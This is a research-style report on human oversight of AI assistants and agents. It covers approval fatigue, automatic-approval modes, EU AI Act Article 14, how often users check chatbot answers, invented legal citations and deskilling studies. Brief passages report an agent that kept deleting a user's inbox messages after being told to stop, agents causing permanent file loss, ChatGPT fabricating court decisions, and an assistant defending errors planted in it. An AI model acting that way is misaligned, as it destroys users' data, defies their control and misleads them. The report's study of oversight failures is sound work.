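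But a plan also contains more to object to. If users have a 3% chance of objecting to each step, they could reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without reading any step more carefully than they read a single command. Many rejections probably mean that the user prefers another approach, not that they noticed a danger. Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps in plans, so we can't tell from its figures how many people would catch one.

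Approving a plan also doesn't cover mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. In the invoice example, a plan to prepare a summary and send it to the auditor would have looked fine. People seem to want checks along the way. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the finished result.

### Growing skill or growing complacency?

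Many people stop answering approval prompts one by one as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (the work an agent does before it stops or the user stops it), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

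Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, with experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. They may instead have stopped checking because nothing bad has happened so far. The rise in interruptions seems to support Anthropic's interpretation, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as small. The rate nearly doubled, but that is only four more interruptions in every 100 turns.

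Interruptions could also rise without users becoming more skilled. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but once they turn on automatic approval, they have to interrupt it. If each turn had four requests and a user refused 3% of requests, they would refuse at least one in about 11% of turns, so switching to automatic approval could remove more refusals than it adds interruptions. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who disliked working with the agent probably quit before reaching 750 sessions.

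Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Practitioners' own accounts contain evidence for both skill and complacency. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

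| What practitioners reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Interrupting, redirecting or stopping the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Reading permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Letting the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Having become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| Approving requests by default | 20.6% |

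The first two rows suggest that people concentrate on the riskiest requests and step in when they need to. The last three look more like complacency, though light monitoring may be sensible when the agent can't reach anything important. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

These answers may be too favourable because people were describing their own diligence. They are also somewhat inconsistent, since 70.1% said in another question that they paid close attention to permissions, far more than said they read the requests carefully.

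Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents mishandling files or of weaknesses that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, which developers call "YOLO mode" (you only live once). In 31, the approval prompt had not given the user enough information, and a few reports involved both problems. Among reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files or undo the harm, 40% involved some permanent loss.

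The 80 reports are not strong evidence of complacency, because automatic approval may be no more common among failures than in ordinary use. They make up 28% of the total, and Anthropic's users turned on automatic approval in 20% to over 40% of sessions. This comparison is very rough, because the reports cover 13 products and some may not mention the setting. The reports also can't show how many mistakes people caught, since few users would write a public report about a request they had refused.

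Skill and complacency probably both play a part. Experienced users seem to shift their attention from individual requests to the agent's progress and results, and many also admit to reading approval prompts less carefully. None of these studies shows whether they catch more mistakes as a result. Anthropic's finding that users above novice level succeed more often doesn't settle this, because a session can succeed even if the agent did something harmful during it. Researchers could plant errors in the sessions of new and experienced users and count how many each group stopped. But if experienced users stopped fewer, the count wouldn't show whether long use had weakened their ability to check or only their attention.

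### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for recruitment and credit scoring. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside it, but the article also depends on people noticing when a system goes wrong. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

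- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure to bring it to a safe halt.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

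None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

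Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argued in February that such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from selling agents that work without interruption, but its testers' results suggest that frequent, routine approval prompts give little protection.

The article seems to assume that people who have the means to catch errors will use them, and the evidence for this is mixed. The requirement that overseers be able to interpret the output has the best support, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved far fewer unsafe requests when they could see the relevant facts. But being able to refuse is clearly not enough, since all of Anthropic's testers could have refused the dangerous command and 86% approved it.

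Awareness of automation bias seems less likely to help much. Training in AI did not fully protect the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial from flawed advice. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents knew that they had become less careful, so people can evidently be inattentive and know it. Asking overseers whether they feel in control would not reveal the problem. Yan's participants reported high control in all three groups, including the one where 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead.

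A stop button helps only if someone is watching and the system stops when it is pressed. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. This is a good reason to have a control that works whether or not the model follows instructions, as the article's stop button presumably would, although stopping an agent doesn't restore what it has already deleted.

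A second reviewer might help less than expected. If two of Anthropic's testers had checked each dangerous command independently, each with a 13.6% chance of refusing it, at least one would have refused about 25% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because two people reading the same uninformative prompt would be likely to miss many of the same dangers. People may be much better at confirming a biometric match, which is a different task, but adding reviewers doesn't guarantee a reliable check.

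Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could measure that share by planting errors, as Anthropic did. Ideally, the test would use the people who will do the job, and the planted errors would be about as common as real ones.

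## How much checking happens in everyday use?

In a large collection of chatbot conversations, users questioned about 29% of the answers that made a checkable claim. That figure excludes any checking they did outside the chat. Surveys cover what people remember and are willing to admit, and court cases about invented citations show some of the mistakes that users didn't catch. None of these sources gives a reliable overall rate of checking, but each includes people who used an assistant's output without checking it, or who checked it only by asking the assistant again.

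### What users say next

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs, each made up of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. Nearly two thirds came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly. The rest came from WildChat, whose users had agreed to let researchers keep their chats with ChatGPT. A language model sorted the replies into four groups. If an assistant writes that applications close on Friday according to an agency's official notice, the labels work like this:

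- **Checking:** the user asks for evidence or confirmation, for example where the notice says so.
- **Challenging:** the user disputes the answer or offers another, for example that the notice says Monday. A reply that also asks for a source still counts as challenging.
- **Accepting:** the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer.
- **Not qualifying:** the answer made no claim that the user could check, or the reply did not engage with it.

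About three quarters of the pairs qualified, and users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of those.

Users counted as "accepting" an answer may have doubted or checked it, because a transcript doesn't record private doubts or searches made elsewhere. If Anna had silently struck out "Johnny Cash" and asked for an Australian singer next, she would probably have counted as accepting the answer. So would someone who looked up the agency's notice in another window, found that the assistant was right and carried on. Biswas and Lin also had to leave out every answer that got no reply, including the last one in a conversation, which may often be the one the user acts on.

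The labels contain errors too. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging ones, but only 81% of the accepting ones. If all the wrong accepting labels should have been checks or challenges, the true rate would be around 40%. As with the agreement rates in the first section, a high rate wouldn't necessarily mean good judgement, because the researchers did not assess whether the answers were right.

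Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%). One likely reason is that mistakes in code often cause a visible failure, which makes them easier to notice than weak writing.

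People's tasks predicted their reactions better than the phrasing of the assistant's answers did, though neither predicted them well. Predictions based on the task and the position in the conversation had an AUC of 0.592, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.551 for predictions based on features of the answer such as hedges and links.

### Claims of authority and actual links

Assistants often mentioned research, experts or reports without giving the user a source to open. Biswas and Lin detected such language in 31.9% of qualifying answers and a written web address in 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1. The detector for such language was rough, and in a check of about 20 flagged answers, roughly two thirds had been flagged correctly. If that held for all flagged answers, the ratio would be about 16 to 1.

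The records may also lack links that users saw. The ChatGPT and Gemini conversations in ShareChat did not keep sources displayed outside the text, and even for Perplexity, a search product built around citing sources, only 0.5% of recorded answers contained a written web address. The 1.33% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people could open a source. The records are better evidence that a phrase like "research suggests" is a poor guide to whether a source is available, since the two were almost uncorrelated.

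When an answer included a web address, users were 1.73 times as likely to check it rather than accept it, and 1.86 times as likely to challenge it rather than accept it, after adjustment for topic, length and platform. Links may have helped people find mistakes, as they did for some participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But assistants may also supply links mainly on subjects where users are already sceptical, and these records are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

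### What people do when they miss errors

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a GPT-4 assistant and recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people, recruited from two universities, as they worked with it. Each task had a 15-minute limit:

- **Survival quiz:** participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness on the moon or in a desert, once with the assistant and once without. The assistant gave a wrong ranking with plausible reasons.
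- **Article summary:** participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The assistant's version contained 11 altered facts, which they could find by reading the article.
- **Trip plan:** participants planned a visit to Copenhagen. The assistant gave 20 pieces of false information, such as wrong admission prices, which they could check online.

The assistant defended its errors if anyone questioned them. For the summary and the trip plan, over-reliance was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work. For the quiz, it was how much worse the participant did with the assistant than without it.

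Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar ones, and looked for groups that went with high or low over-reliance. They found five patterns:

| Behaviour | Higher over-reliance | Lower over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted long passages five or six times a minute without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing afterwards |
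| Starting (summary, trip) | No matching pattern | Read the task page closely at the start |
| Consulting (quiz) | Returned to the assistant's answer for each item | Read the answer, then ranked the items independently |
| Editing (summary) | Scrolled quickly and pasted large blocks | Moved to particular places and changed the wording |
| Hesitating (quiz) | Paused, then questioned the assistant and accepted its reply | No matching pattern |

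The last pattern is the most useful for interpreting the conversation records. One participant asked the assistant for its ranking, argued with it about their disagreements and reported that "it convinced me". Others asked questions such as whether the moon has any air. Biswas and Lin would have counted many of these messages as checking or challenging, but the people who sent them still over-relied on the assistant. Asking an assistant to confirm its own answer is a weak check, and it was useless with this one.

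Some of the other patterns partly reflect how the study measured over-reliance. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs will also paste the errors in them, and someone who writes a very short summary will keep few errors even without checking. Participants also had good reason to hurry, and the researchers had told them to use the assistant and warned that their pay might be cut if they didn't take the experiment seriously. Liu and colleagues suggest that software could use these patterns to prompt people to check, but acknowledge that they had too little data to build a reliable detector.

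### Handing over judgement

Some answers can't be checked by looking up a fact. A person who asks an assistant whether to leave a partner, or what to write to them, may be letting it make a judgement that depends on the person's own values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They used automated analysis so that they did not have to read private chats. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

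The researchers rated each conversation for its potential to do three things: give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral or personal judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe rating was for potential to create false beliefs, which applied to fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treated as a risk factor, not a harm in itself. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness than in technical ones.

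In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were dating. Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and said how many hours to wait before sending them. The users seemed to send the messages nearly unchanged and come back for the next one. Other users called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

These are ratings of potential, because a transcript seldom shows what the person believed or did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues also point out that deferring to someone is not always harmful. A person may ask for help with a message and get one that says exactly what they meant. But some users returned to say they regretted sending the assistant's words, and one said "it wasn't me".

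A low rate can still affect many people. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and one in 2,000 had severe potential for harm, that would be 50,000 a day.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Only some people rate their chats, and they usually do so before they can know how the advice turned out, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether the advice was good. They suggest, however, that a company can't rely on complaints to find such conversations. Among rated conversations, these became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause, which may include changes in the assistant or in who chose to leave ratings.

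### What people say about trust and checking

Surveys can cover checking that never appears in a chat. Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the consultancy KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Of these, 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

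That last figure looks close to the 71% of answers that Biswas and Lin's users accepted, but the survey counted people who had skipped a check, whereas the conversation study counted answers. Someone who checks 95 answers out of 100 could still truthfully say they had relied on AI without evaluating it. People may also exaggerate how much they check, as some of Salerno and colleagues' respondents probably did.

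Use of AI tools can grow while trust in them falls. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, while the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. The respondents chose to take part and may not represent all developers. A developer can distrust a tool and still find it worth using if running the code quickly exposes most mistakes. Others use AI because their employer expects it or a deadline leaves too little time to work without it. Regular use also gives people more chances to see the tool fail.

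Average trust among users can fall without anyone changing their mind if new users are more sceptical than existing ones. Suppose 40 people in a firm use an assistant and 60% of them trust it. If another 40 start using it and only 30% of them trust it, average trust among users drops from 60% to 45%.

Surveys of lawyers mostly measure whether they use AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. It also cites a report by 8am, a legal software company, that found most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools. The company benefits if AI seems normal in the profession, so its report is weak evidence. Neither figure measures how often lawyers check AI output. According to *Bryan Garner on Words*, no bar survey tracks how carefully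 lawyers check their citations.

### Invented cases in court

Court filings are one of the few places where unchecked output leaves a public record. The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim. Their brief, mentioned in the first section, cited six non-existent decisions. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about such material, when the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had persisted after the warning.

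At the time, Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about the case, hoped that the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Lawyers evidently kept making it. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involved people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

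AI-related court penalties have grown. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reports that a court ordered an Alabama lawyer to pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees. Such penalties haven't ended the problem, likely for several reasons.

Many of the people who file invented cases have no lawyer. They have no licence to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*. They may also find it hard to check a citation, or not know that they need to. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 self-represented people in the United States whom courts had fined since mid-2023, a small number compared with the hundreds of such cases in the database.

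Lawyers can be wrong about what their tools do. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that her AI platform was connected to a legal database and checked its own citations. It did not check them, and invented cases appeared in eight filings. A warning to check ChatGPT's work might not have helped her, because she thought the platform had already done so. The surrounding system can also hide that an assistant is involved. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary case, apparently taken from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

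Growing use also matters, because even a small share of careless users produces more cases when many more people use the tools. The number of invented citations that reach a court depends on how many citations AI supplies, what share of them are invented, and what share of those nobody checks. If use doubled and the share invented fell by 60%, the total would fall by 20% even if people checked no more carefully.

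Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a fall of 19%. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI. If he is right, the fall is not evidence that people check more. Part of the fall may also disappear as courts rule on more filings and Charlotin finds the rulings.

Better models may also replace invented cases with errors that are harder to spot. An assistant can cite a real decision that doesn't support the argument, or one that a higher court has overturned. Looking up the citation confirms only that the decision exists. The user would have to read the decision to catch the first error and search later rulings to catch the second.

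### What the court lists leave out

Charlotin's database mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It omits fabrications that nobody noticed and ones a lawyer removed before filing. It also omits filings in which AI helped and the citations were sound, so dividing its 2,334 cases by the number of lawyers who use AI would not give a failure rate.

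Sobel, Liu and Park examined citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. Their abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), reports no spike in invalid citations after generative AI spread. About 6% of citations were defective throughout the period, including the years before ChatGPT.

This suggests that invented cases are still a small part of all citation errors, but it doesn't show that they are rare enough to ignore. If AI added one invented case per 1,000 citations, the defect rate would rise only from 6.0% to 6.1%, which a study of this kind could easily miss. The errors also differ in their effects, since a reader can often find the right case despite a wrong page number but can't find a decision that a chatbot made up. Sobel and colleagues found it very hard to distinguish invented cases from ordinary citation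 errors automatically, so the number of invented citations that courts have never noticed is unknown.

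## Does long use weaken the ability to check?

Nobody has yet shown directly that long use of an AI assistant makes people worse at checking its work. There is good evidence that people learn less from an unfamiliar task when they let an assistant do it. Studies of doctors have had mixed results on whether AI weakens skills that people already have.

A developer might approve an agent's code without noticing a serious bug for three different reasons. She may have lost the skill to find it through lack of practice. She may have used assistants since her training and never acquired the skill. Or she may have the skill but not have looked closely this time. Such reduced effort may also explain many of the errors in Shaw and Nave's one-session experiments. The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. A reward for careful work might increase her effort the same day, but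 it wouldn't teach her to debug.

### The irony of automation

The worry is much older than chatbots. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered factory processes and aircraft in which a person watches an automatic controller and takes over if it fails. The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest.
2. The operator stops controlling the process by hand and loses practice. Physical skills deteriorate, and seldom-used knowledge becomes harder to recall.
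3. The operator also loses track of what the process is doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for its current state, but an emergency allows no time for that.
4. The operator has to take over when something is wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

Automation leaves people with the hardest cases and little practice for handling them. Watching for failures is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Bainbridge called the situation ironic because designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them, then depend on them when the system fails.

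The operators of the first automated plants had learned to run them by hand. Bainbridge warned that later generations could not be expected to have those skills, and that the most successful systems might need the most operator training because people so rarely have to intervene. Someone who reviews 50 pieces of an assistant's work a week will see an error about every two weeks if 1% are wrong, but only about every 20 weeks if 0.1% are.

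The argument doesn't fully apply to AI assistants. A lawyer checking a brief usually has more time than an operator whose plant is overheating. People can also give an assistant the hard parts of a job and keep the routine ones, although they would still lose practice at the hard parts.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

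Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations (a fall of 6.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

The study didn't randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI or not, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the later period, with or without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of the patients, so the researchers couldn't fully adjust for differences between the two groups. They also had no data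 on how long the doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

The fall was largest at the two centres that had the highest detection rates at the start. This could partly be regression to the mean, since a centre that has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, but this difference could be due to chance.

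Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the later examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But detection would also have fallen, with and without AI, if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma after decades of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, which is closer to reduced effort than to lost skill.

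*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of clinical deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested for it in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

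| Share of examinations with a finding | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI period than before it, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A loss as large as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely in this group. But these doctors did not find more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI and showed no clear loss or gain after it was removed. By then, however, they had well over a year of extra practice, which could have hidden a loss.

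Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm might be temporary. This fits the idea of reduced effort, but not all the evidence supports it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed detection for three years at a single centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, but doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time.

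### Programmers learning a new library

The best evidence on acquiring skill comes from a randomised experiment at Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

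The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance, although four people without it ran out of time and nobody with it did. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions. People without the assistant typically ran into three errors while working, compared with one for people with it, and had to resolve them alone, so they got more practice at debugging.

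Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
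| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked for explanations or worked out the code themselves learned about as much as those without AI. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code were the slowest and learned the least. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach. Those who asked for repeated fixes may have been struggling from the start, so the table can't show that a different approach would have helped them.

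The experiment shows people failing to gain a skill, not losing one, because nobody knew the Trio library beforehand. It also covers only about an hour. Participants were told to work as fast as they could and had no need to use Trio again, so someone learning it for a job might have asked more questions. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did because agents require less of the user, but the experiment didn't include an agent.

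*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants took tests without AI before and after a period when they could ask it for help. Their skills developed less when that help replaced their own reasoning.

AI doesn't always hinder learners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. With three people in each group, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. But the result is plausible, because a tool that highlights a suspicious spot still leaves the trainee to examine it, whereas a programmer who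 receives finished code gets much less practice. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts taught their trainees to look more carefully.

### What workers say about their own thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work about 936 tasks they had done with it and how much critical thinking each had involved. All of them used AI at least once a week, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025). People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own skills reported more. Lee and colleagues also found that critical thinking shifted towards verifying information, fitting the AI's answers into the work and overseeing the task.

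Such a survey can show where people feel they put their effort, but not whether their abilities changed, because nobody tested them before or after they began using AI. The link with confidence doesn't establish a cause either. Someone who trusts an assistant to tidy up a routine email and gives it little thought may be saving their attention for something more important. People may also misreport their own thinking, especially if they didn't notice what they had failed to check.

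The headline of *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) describes a loss that the survey didn't measure. The article quotes a warning from Lee and colleagues that automation can leave people's judgement "atrophied and unprepared", but this restates Bainbridge's argument and isn't a survey result.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

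In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more plans, actions and reasoning than a person can follow, which leads to approval fatigue. Users then get less practice at the judgement they need for oversight. If companies train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage checking even more.

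Their paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the evidence it describes supports some steps better than others.

| Step in the argument | What the cited evidence shows | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Users stop examining an agent's work closely | Experienced developers treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, and assume code is right if it passes its tests | Their attention keeps declining as they use agents for longer |
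| Oversight weakens the skills it needs | Some studies of other AI tools report lost skill or lower vigilance | Months of overseeing agents have the same effect |
| Poor oversight makes agents harder to oversee | Users prefer flattering models and rate some disempowering conversations favourably | Careless approvals train agents to discourage checking |

Mitchell and colleagues call the last step a "potential" feedback loop. They describe no experiment that tested how well people check agents' work before and after a long period of overseeing them, which is the evidence most needed to support their main claim.

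They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up, and cite users' complaints about losing concentration and recordings of reduced brain connectivity in people using a language model. The difference between searching and authorising is real and makes adaptation harder. The brain recordings are weaker evidence because people who hand over part of a task would be expected to think less about it at the time. That alone doesn't show that they would do worse later without the model.

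Overseeing an AI's work can also be good practice if the person does it actively. A developer who reads an agent's changes, predicts what they will do and then runs them practises several of the skills she needs. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two programmers who questioned the assistant about its code had the highest average score. The risk Mitchell and colleagues describe seems greatest for people who mostly click "approve".

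### Which skills does checking still need?

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it any more, and people may learn something more useful instead. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had made possible for them. Of these, 36.9% described work they could not do before, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as building for AI agents and directing them.

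These benefits are real if the developers' accounts are accurate, but people may be poorly equipped to check work they couldn't do until recently. Choudhuri makes the related point that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so the developer has to judge it.

Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering a command's exact syntax will matter less as AI writes more code. People who check that code still need to read it, find out why it fails and know the concepts well enough to recognise a bad design. Debugging, where the group with AI fell furthest behind, is therefore one of the most important skills for programmers to keep.

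In other fields, too, people can safely lose some skills but not others. A lawyer can forget how to format a citation but still needs to know how to read a decision. In a colonoscopy, AI can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to bring the whole lining of the bowel into view.

People don't always need to be able to do a whole task themselves to check the result. Bainbridge noted that when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't retrace its decisions and can judge only whether the result is acceptable. For example, a transport manager who knows the business could notice that the computer had put frozen food in an unrefrigerated van, without understanding the mathematics of routing or being able to work out the best route for 500 deliveries by hand.

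Finished work is a poor guide to whether someone has these skills, as Ma and colleagues' complete but badly understood notebooks showed. Yao (2026) makes the same point about 10,419 competitive programmers in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. With AI's help, a programmer who practises with it and one who lets it replace practice can produce equally good work. Yao's data suggest that qualifying rounds that ban AI separate the two. An employer could give staff faulty work to check without an assistant, then repeat the test a year later with new faults of the same difficulty. If staff tried equally hard both times, a fall in their scores would be better evidence of lost skill than a low first score, which could mean that they had never learned to find such faults.

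## What reduces over-reliance, and at what cost?

Several remedies make people accept fewer wrong answers, but many of them also make people accept fewer right ones. The most promising remedies help people tell right answers from wrong ones, either by making answers easier to check or by warning about particular cases. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven remedies improved appropriate reliance, five made it worse and six had no explicit effect. A designer who picks a remedy because it sounds sensible therefore has a real chance of making reliance worse.

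### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they see or accept an AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. People seldom analyse each suggestion an AI makes and tend to settle on a general rule about when to follow it, a habit that cognitive forcing aims to interrupt.

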